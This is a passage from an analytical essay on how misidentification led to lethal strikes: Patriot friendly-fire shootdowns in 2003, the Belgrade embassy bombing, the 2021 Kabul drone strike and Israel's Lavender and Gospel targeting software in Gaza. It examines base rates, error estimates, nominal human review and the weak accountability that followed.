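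The accounts disagree about what was on the radar. Central Command said the batteries mistook White's jet for a missile, but according to Hawley, the system had reported a missile where there was nothing. Investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

Either error is plausible. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes what he saw as a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. The screens sometimes showed missiles that did not exist or showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy jet. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan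 had already had trouble with false tracks, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

Riggs had left the unit before the shooting, and his account of it relies on unnamed sources. He reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which would have left investigators without recordings like the Vincennes tapes.

### A power to refuse without independent information

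In both cases people could have prevented the launch, but to decide well they needed some way to tell a false alarm from a real one.

A Patriot crew sees icons on a screen, which MIT Technology Review describes as the computers' conclusions. The Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. The crew's only other check was the IFF query, but the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a contact as a missile, so the crew learned nothing new when they got no answer. In the F/A-18 case, the second battery's report also added little if the same interference or classification software had misled both batteries.

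Refusing to fire saves lives only if the crew can tell false alarms from real missiles. In the 2003 war, American Patriots made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. If the crews had refused two of the 11 at random, they would have had one chance in 55 of picking both aircraft. Otherwise, they would have let at least one missile through.

One reason to refuse was that enemy missiles were far rarer than coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Defense Science Board (2005), a review by advisers to the US defense secretary, counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down only about one in 20,000 of those flights, but real missiles were so rare that the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the American engagements. Knowing this would have made a crew more suspicious of a lone missile symbol,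 but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, took the point about rarity further. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was never any reason to fire at an aeroplane. He was right about aeroplanes, but both crews thought they were firing at missiles.

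In the F/A-18 case, according to Riggs, an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The speed might have exposed the mistake if the track was White's jet. But Hawley believes the track was a phantom, in which case the tab would have shown the speed of a nonexistent target, which could have resembled a missile's.

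According to Riggs's sources, another battery, about 100 miles to the south, refused an order to fire at White's wingman, whose jet the system had just relabelled as a ballistic missile. This battery was further from the front and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held their fire, and the wingman got back to the carrier. The next day, the battery that had fired on White had lost contact with the command centre when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

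### Blame and redesign

The British and American authorities published their findings on the Tornado on the same day in May 2004. They agreed that the Patriot crew had followed their rules and that the aircraft's IFF had failed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to that failure, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined no one. In Britain, Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Most of the RAF board's contributory factors concerned how the US Army had programmed, equipped and trained its Patriot batteries. The American release made the IFF failure look like the main explanation, but the other safeguards should protect a friendly pilot whose IFF has failed.

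Defense Science Board members, whose full report is classified, came closer to the British view. They found that Mode 4 had performed very badly throughout the war and were puzzled that nobody had fixed it after many exercises showed the same weakness. They said that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that its largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. They warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

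The official accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown are harder to reconcile. Central Command took 20 months to publish its findings. Its summary, as NBC News quotes it, stated that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" but gave no details. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a general's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. But the Washington Post quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Perhaps Central Command rejected the recommendation, or did not count a reprimand as discipline. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved and that hindsight had led the board to believe the director had enough evidence. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either. He told Riggs that he objected to the Army's failure to warn pilots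 that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

The first remedy came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

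Other changes addressed what the crews had lacked. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio to connect battalion command centres with higher headquarters, and software to classify contacts better and match tracks from different radars. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and wanted the Tornado to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Defense Science Board asked for operators to have more control, supported by new displays, software and training.

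Giving operators more control helps only if they can exercise it. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of such systems, a rule similar to its later policy on autonomous weapons. Hawley says officials treated a "warm body" at the console as enough to comply. The general who commissioned his study described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert through that and then make a sound decision. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

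By 2006 the Army was testing new Patriot software together with a fire coordination centre, a larger command post meant to take over engagement decisions from two people in a van. Hawley, whose team evaluated the test, reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units nevertheless described the system as in good order. Trainees now learn to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of later upgrades still produced such incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

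## Two strikes on misidentified targets: the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a family in Kabul in 2021

The crews on the warships and in the Patriot batteries had minutes or seconds to decide. The planners of the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 had several weeks, and the Americans who fired a missile at a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched it for eight hours. In both strikes the weapons hit where they were aimed, killing three Chinese journalists in Belgrade and an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, in Kabul.

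### From a street address to a set of coordinates

In the spring of 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression in Kosovo. CIA officers suggested a new target, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which handled military purchasing. They had its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but needed coordinates for a satellite-guided bomb.

Two official accounts describe how the US came to target the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), published by the State Department, is the explanation that a US envoy gave the Chinese government in June. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the testimony that its director, George Tenet, gave to Congress in July.

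In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the address on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate, so the officer estimated its position from the numbering of other streets. The maps did show the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, and the officer knew their addresses. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assigned each building's number to the point where its line met the boulevard.

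This method works only if parallel streets are numbered in the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides and numbering that continues when a street changes its name. If one street is numbered from the river and the next from the railway, the house opposite number 2 could be number 60. According to Pickering, several of these assumptions were wrong for New Belgrade. The estimated location was actually that of the Chinese embassy, in a side street about 300 metres from the directorate.

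The US military teaches such techniques, called intersection and resection, for finding distant points on land. An error of 300 metres may not matter much to a patrol that can look around when it arrives, but it matters a great deal when the location is used to aim a bomb.

The CIA held three meetings on the proposed target, but nobody at any of them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The package that went to the military contained no warning that the location was an estimate. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that senior officers would have challenged the location if the target folder had named the method used to find it (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*).

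### Why the databases could not catch the error

Reviewers then ran the coordinates through several databases to see whether an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship stood nearby. Such a check can only compare the target's position with the recorded positions of protected sites. The Chinese embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old address, about four miles away, so the check did not flag the target.

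The directorate's address was attached to the wrong building, and the embassy's record was out of date. Neither mistake alone would have led to the embassy's destruction.

The embassy's real address was easy to find. It was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but nobody copied it into a database. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, and that maintaining them was unrewarding work which managers often cut first. Pickering added that military sites came first because they endangered American forces. An out-of-date embassy entry endangered only the people inside the embassy, rather than American pilots, who could be killed if the entry for a missile battery was out of date.

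Early public statements put much of the blame on old maps. Tenet thought the 1997 map had received too much attention, since any city map starts to go out of date as soon as it is printed. Hamre said the agency that drew it was not at fault, because the officer had used it for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Both arguments are reasonable, but an officer whose map labelled the building "Chinese embassy" would have been very unlikely to mark it as a procurement office.

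Tenet also said that the misidentification would not have occurred if the databases had held the embassy's correct location. He was probably right about the embassy, but newer data would have left the method of finding addresses just as dangerous. If the estimate had landed on an ordinary block of flats, even a perfectly current database might not have flagged the error, because flats do not usually appear on lists of protected sites.

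### Several reviews, one source

After the CIA, staff at US European Command and the Pentagon reviewed the target. They asked about its military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to people nearby. No one asked whether the directorate was in that building. Hamre acknowledged that officers at the approval stage did not normally question a target's location.

European Command checked the coordinates against a database, but the entry there came from analysts at the government's mapping agency who were working on the same target. Pickering called the process circular. The check could catch a mistyped digit, but not correctly typed coordinates for the wrong building. The "no-hit" list of places to avoid didn't help either, because the databases shared information and all had the embassy's old address. As in the warehouse example, the extra reviews added little protection.

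Satellite photographs were a separate source, but they showed an office building with no visible flag or seal. Hamre pointed out that an office in a large city, unlike an oil refinery, is not easy to recognise from above.

The record of success made people less careful. Hamre said that American forces and their allies had attacked more than 900 targets and that this was the only one misidentified while planners were developing it. Pickering thought such results had given everyone confidence in the procedures. But most of those targets had not come from the CIA, so their success rate was poor evidence about this one. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), written for the Congressional Research Service, cites reports that this was the only target the agency selected in the 78-day campaign. Tenet said the CIA had never before proposed and assembled a complete target package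 on its own, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

One intelligence officer did have independent information. His normal work had nothing to do with the target, but he heard of it by chance and remembered reading some years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found more information that supported him, but he did not yet know that the building was on the list for bombing, and he left for a training course without passing the information on.

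He learned this when he returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May. He called Naples again and reached a different officer, who told him the bomber was already on its way. According to Tenet, the people in Naples understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate, and so was a legitimate target. At about midnight in Belgrade, a B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy.

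### Penalties, payments and China's disbelief

Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence. Hamre said at the same hearing that the Defense Department was responsible for the error, since its aircraft had dropped the bombs. Neither man lost his job over the bombing.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, among them a senior officer and four managers. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000), a Voice of America report, lists warnings and letters of reprimand that also barred the recipients from pay rises and promotion for a year. A lawyer for one of those punished called them scapegoats for a systemic failure. His complaint has some force, because the announced penalties fell only on CIA staff although military reviewers had missed the same error. But the agency could plausibly fault people who had let a rough estimate pass as fact. *CIA sacks officer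 over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the agency withheld the names of those it punished and that Tenet commended the officer who had tried to raise the alarm.

| Payment | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, for the dead and injured | $4.5 million | "Voluntary humanitarian payment", made in August 1999 without admitting legal liability |
| United States, for the embassy | $28 million | Agreed in December 1999, subject to approval by Congress |
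| China, for damage by protesters to US diplomatic buildings | $2.87 million | Conditional on the American payment for the embassy |

China accepted compensation but never accepted the US explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) argues that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that it updated its target databases often, and that using an army field technique to aim bombs made no sense. After the CIA announced its penalties, the ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) added that the embassy and the intended target looked completely different and that it was hard to believe every level of review had failed. The ministry again demanded punishment for those responsible.

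The objection about the reviews is weak because they all relied on the same coordinates and the same old address. An internal memorandum also fits the American account. In the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), released ten years later, a disciplinary board asks whether the people who prepared the target had told anyone that its location was uncertain. Officials trying to trace a mistake would ask this. The memorandum doesn't rule out a secret kept from the board, but China has published no evidence of one. The suspicion has lasted anyway. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that Xi Jinping wrote on the 25th anniversary that the bombing was something "we should never forget".

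### Eight hours of video in Kabul

In August 2021 American forces were evacuating people from Kabul's airport before their final withdrawal. On the 26th a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans there. A strike cell in Qatar, a team that directs drones and chooses their targets, was trying to prevent another attack.

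General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), the head of U.S. Central Command, later said that the team received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, some of which conflicted with what the drones showed. He said several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, while others pointed to a particular compound, and the team sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it.

At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August a white Corolla arrived at the compound. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The drones followed him for the rest of the day.

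| Local time | What the drones showed | What the team thought or had just heard | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men from the car took a bag from a third | The bomber of 26 August had used a computer bag | A man collecting a laptop |
| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unloaded bags and jugs | An ISIS-K leader was reportedly delivering supplies | Supplies for an office |
| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the boot | The load was explosives | Water to take home |
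| 4:51 p.m. | A man approached the parked car | He was a fellow conspirator | A relative coming out to meet him |

The New York Times investigated the strike soon afterwards and concluded that the men had been loading containers of water. The office they visited belonged to the aid organisation.

The video was live and mostly clear, but it gave the team little evidence of whether the driver was a bomber or an aid worker. Suppose one car in five in Kabul was a white Corolla (an invented figure). Even if the attackers were certain to use one, a match would multiply the odds that this was their car by only five. Picking up colleagues, carrying containers and making several stops fit a bomber about as well as an aid worker, so each of these observations should have left the odds roughly unchanged, however many the team collected.

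The team became more certain instead. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. The Kabul team mostly saw what was there but misinterpreted it, whereas people on the Vincennes had reported an altitude that was not on their screens.

The first step in the identification was probably the weakest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought the likely failure was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and then to the car. McKenzie still maintained that the compound was definitely connected to ISIS-K, since rockets came from it the next day. Even if he was right, a person could have visited the compound without being an attacker.

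McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had lacked the time to study the target's "pattern of life", meaning its normal routine. Both statements can be true, because a team can watch a car for a full eight hours without learning what its driver does on an ordinary day.

The car stopped in the courtyard of Ahmadi's family home, three kilometres from the airport. The commander there, General Chris Donahue, had approved the strike, according to Janes. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired one Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car to reduce the danger to others. The team had reported two men at the scene and no civilians. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but Said found that nobody noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News.

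Expectation also affected how the team interpreted the explosion. The fireball was larger than a Hellfire normally produces, which the team took as a sign of explosives in the car. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Central Command acknowledged within about six hours that civilians might have died, but its leaders kept defending the strike. According to PBS's *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters within days that the strike appeared to have been "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September and said he was "fully responsible".

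### No crime and no discipline

Said interviewed 29 people, including 22 who took part in the strike. His full report is classified, but the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. He concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed they were stopping an attack, and that the car, its driver and its contents had posed no threat. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The teams supporting the drones, for example, could add context only by typing into a secure chat.

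Said also found no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his phrase "an aggregate process breakdown". His finding did not rule out lesser faults, and he passed his report to the chain of command to consider them. *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* (Hadley, 2021) reports that two senior commanders reviewed it in December and recommended no action against anyone. One was McKenzie, who had accepted full responsibility three months earlier and was now helping to decide whether to punish his own subordinates.

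Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's organisation, objected to Said's findings in a joint statement with the ACLU, the American civil liberties group that represented the organisation. Kwon said he could not understand how the military had followed an aid worker for eight hours without finding out who he was. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that the inquiry amounted to real accountability. Members of Congress also called for restitution to the family. McKenzie had said in September only that the military was considering payments.

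Said defended the team by saying that it worked under great pressure, three days after a massacre, when the truth was much harder to see than it was afterwards. That is a fair reason not to prosecute an analyst who missed a child on a screen, but a weaker one for taking no action at any level, because commanders had designed the process that left the analysts' first assumption unchallenged. The CIA punished seven people over the Belgrade strike, even though responsibility for that failure was also spread across many people. One possible reason for the difference is that the Belgrade officer used a technique that was plainly wrong for the job, while the Kabul team made a series of judgements that each looked reasonable. Another is that China could put pressure on Washington and Ahmadi's relatives could not.

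### The civilian-harm programme

For urgent strikes in cities, Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand. In *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021), the Center for Civilians in Conflict asked for much more, arguing that the Kabul strike followed twenty years of repeated mistakes. In December 2021 The New York Times published a large set of Pentagon files on civilian casualties, which showed similar misreadings in earlier air strikes.

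Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, ordered the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in January 2022, and the Pentagon published it that August. It covered all American operations and created specialist posts at military commands, along with a centre to collect and teach lessons. Cuts later removed much of this staff.

Some of the new staff were to study who lived and worked in the area of a military operation, what its buildings were for, and what would happen to people if an attack damaged the water or power supply. In Belgrade, someone with this job would have had a reason to look up the embassies, and a current list would have exposed the error.

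Others were to act as a "red team", arguing against the prevailing view of a target. In Kabul, this would have been more useful than another drone. A challenger could have pointed out that an innocent driver would have behaved much the same, and might then have asked who occupied the building where the men spent much of the day. McKenzie learned only afterwards that an American aid organisation had an office there, which overhead cameras were unlikely to show.

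Someone who questions a target also needs enough authority to delay the attack. The officer who telephoned Naples in 1999 had correct information about the directorate and told someone working on the target three days before the bombing. He was still trying to reach the right person when the bomber was in the air.

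## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer had marked as a target in Gaza in 2023, whereas the American team in Kabul had watched one car for eight hours. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October, Israel's bombing soon used up the targets that analysts had prepared. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

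Most of what is publicly known about the software that helped to fill the gap comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected many of the claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) then published a technical analysis based on public statements, interviews and data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

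### What the three programs do

Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. In a 2023 lecture, a data-science chief of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or shares its technology. The tool uses "positive-unlabelled learning", in which engineers supply records of suspected militants and of the general population, without marking who else in the population is a militant. The software looks for features that set the suspects apart and scores everyone else by how many of those features they have. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

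No one in the training data is labelled "confirmed civilian", so the data cannot be used to measure directly how often the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter. To estimate that, someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

The Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says these include the family homes of suspected militants, military sites such as tunnels, and "power targets", large civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. A former military chief said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that those figures count recommendations, not attacks.

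"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when a target enters a particular place, often the family home.

All three are decision-support systems because people decide separately whether to attack. The evidence about what they do is much stronger for some claims than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings to attack | Documented: the IDF confirms it | Analysts must investigate each suggestion |
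| Lavender exists | Documented in general terms | It is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources |
| Lavender scores people as suspected militants | Sourced anonymously; the 2023 lecture describes a similar tool | Denied |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Sourced anonymously (four officers) | Denied: no such kill list exists |
| About 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong | Sourced anonymously | No figure given in its replies |
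| An officer approved each target in about 20 seconds | Sourced anonymously | Denied: an analyst must verify each target |
| "Where's Daddy?" reports when a target reaches a location | Documented: Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool | Not addressed in its reply to the Guardian |
| Rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant | Sourced anonymously (two officers) | Denied: commanders assess each strike individually |

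The IDF says it uses no artificial intelligence that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, which is hard to reconcile with the lecture. The lecturer described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and said it had found Hamas missile commanders in 2021. The IDF may mean that a person's score is only a lead, or that the database and the tool in the lecture are separate things. Sylvia (2025) notes that the IDF has not let outsiders examine its systems, so they cannot tell which explanation is correct. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

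### Labels, phones and locations

A source who worked with Lavender's data-science team told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If that data labels a rescue dispatcher as a militant, the software learns to associate dispatchers' phone use with militants and gives other dispatchers a high score.

The features used to identify suspected militants may also be misleading. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, suggests treating people as more suspicious if they share a chat group with a known militant or often change phones or addresses. Changes of phone or address are nearly worthless as evidence during a war, because bombing and evacuation orders force civilians to move and replace phones too. Human Rights Watch could not establish which features Lavender uses.

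Much of the evidence is about a phone, so identifying a target depends on an assumption about who is using it. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a random man. The army then bombed that person at home with his family. Accurate intelligence about the militant could therefore still lead to the wrong man. Lavender also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

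Inferring which building a phone is in is also unreliable. A mobile network can estimate a phone's location from the towers the phone can reach, but Human Rights Watch considers neither this method nor GPS data from the phone accurate enough on its own to locate a particular person for an attack. Power cuts and network damage made the tower-based estimates less accurate. In a crowded district, an error the width of one house is enough to place the phone in a different family's home.

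Officers also needed to know how many other people were in the house. Abraham's sources said a program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. Suppose a hypothetical neighbourhood had ten houses with ten people in each, and half the residents fled. The program would count five people in every house, which gives the correct total of 50. But if those 50 people had crowded into two of the houses, each would hold 25 and the other eight would be empty, so the count would be wrong for every house. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

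Human Rights Watch found data online that included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the Israeli military used them, but they resembled journalists' descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuation and planning operations.

A correct location can also go stale overnight. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three of Abraham's sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the target was not there. Officers knew how to catch this error, since they sometimes checked the location again before an attack, but they did not always do so.

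### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time, and the army then authorised officers to rely on its list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, the calculation is simple:

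37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, presents the figure of 3,700 errors as a finding of the army's own check. But the figure extends the result of a small sample to a much larger list, and nobody is reported to have counted that many errors.

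Sample size is a fairly minor problem. If a hypothetical sample of 300 names contained 30 errors, the true error rate would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.

A bigger problem is that the list kept changing. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that on days without enough targets officers lowered the threshold, which added people with weaker evidence against them. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, of which 30 per cent were wrong (again invented). There would be 2,000 errors among the original names and 5,100 among the added ones, or 7,100 in total. If the staff had drawn their sample when the threshold was at its lowest, 3,700 might be about right.

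It is also unclear what counted as correct, because Abraham describes the test in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as affiliated without being a fighter.

Even a reliable count of people wrongly marked would not show how many of them were attacked, and no public figure shows how many people on the list were. According to Ben Daniel, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November, so most of the 37,000 people marked could not have been targeted in separate strikes by then. One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with other sources' statement that the army approved the list about two weeks into the war. The figure of 3,700 also leaves out relatives and neighbours, and anyone killed in a house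 that the target had already left. It could be far above or far below the number of civilians who died because of such errors.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. His argument is serious, since angry and exhausted analysts make mistakes too, but it can't be tested without an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks, and nobody has reported one. Even if the two rates were equal, a longer list would contain more mistakes. In earlier wars the list contained only a few dozen senior commanders, and at an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 50 would contain five mistakes.

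### The 20-second approval

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. For junior suspects, an officer only had to check that the target was a man, which he could tell from the target's voice. The army assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake.

This would catch a militant's phone in his wife's hands but not in his brother's, and B. said phones passed to other men were the most common source of error. Listening to a voice also couldn't establish whether the man was a militant, where he would be when the bomb fell or who was with him. The army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human" at this stage. After these 20 seconds, the review continued with an examination of expected civilian deaths, but that examination relied on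 the population estimates described above.

Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, who thinks that 20 seconds per target makes meaningful human input nearly impossible. He also suggests that there were too many targets to verify properly. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how many people the army assigned to the job. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each (an invented figure, and perhaps too low), 150 officers working eight-hour days would need about a month. Another of Abraham's sources, who defended the practice, said that the army did not want to spend manpower and time on junior militants, so the lack of time was at least partly the result of a decision about what those checks were worth.

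The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process. The officers' testimony about what they did doesn't strictly contradict these statements, because a directive sets out what analysts should do. Testimony from a handful of officers also cannot establish how every unit worked. Logs showing which records each analyst opened, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute.

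Senior commanders may have had little chance to notice when a target had been poorly checked. The NZ Herald cites a former senior military official who said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. The folder on the Belgrade embassy had the same defect, since it did not explain how the officer had located the building. An internal audit also found that some of the Israeli military's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang, and a commander reading a finished report could not have seen these errors.

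### What later investigations have added

Reporting since 2024 has done more to describe the rules and surveillance behind the strikes than to test Lavender's error rate. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* summarises a December 2024 New York Times investigation that drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found that the limit on expected civilian deaths in planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023 and fell to 10 on 5 November. By late January 2024, it found, nearly all such strikes needed special approval. These findings support the account of the two officers who had told Abraham that the limit was 15 or 20. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call revealed that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service.

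In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. Eurasia Review's *The Language Of Extermination*, an opinion piece about the film, recounts a strike that killed a 12-year-old girl after the military hacked her phone to learn when her father would come home. If the account is accurate, the phone data may have correctly shown when the father would be home, but it also showed that a child was in the house.

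Another interviewee said he knew of an attack in which commanders had accepted 500 deaths to kill one person. According to *İsrailli askerler belgeselde Gazze'yi anlattı!*, a Turkish report on the film, the IDF called this completely false, and Netanyahu ordered the intelligence services to identify the soldiers who had spoken. That order gives the sources an obvious reason to stay anonymous. But according to Diario TI, Shlomi Ben-Meir of the media-monitoring group CAMERA objects that nobody can check their statements against particular orders or strikes, and having a good reason for anonymity does not answer that objection.

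### Who has answered for errors

There is no public record of the military disciplining or prosecuting anyone for an error that involved these systems. WYSO's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into the conduct of troops in Gaza. It had reviewed 150 incidents and reached decisions on five. It opened investigations into two, both shootings by ground troops, and declined to investigate three attacks that killed aid workers. Sariel resigned in September 2024, but over the intelligence failure before 7 October, according to the London Review of Books.

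Tracing an individual error would be difficult. In earlier wars, after a strike on a person, Israeli intelligence checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, and that officers learned only whether the building had been hit. According to TRT Haber's account of Ben Daniel's article, the military recorded as a "terrorist" anyone it killed after the software had flagged them. If so, the records would also list as a "terrorist" a man bombed by mistake because he had borrowed a suspect's phone.

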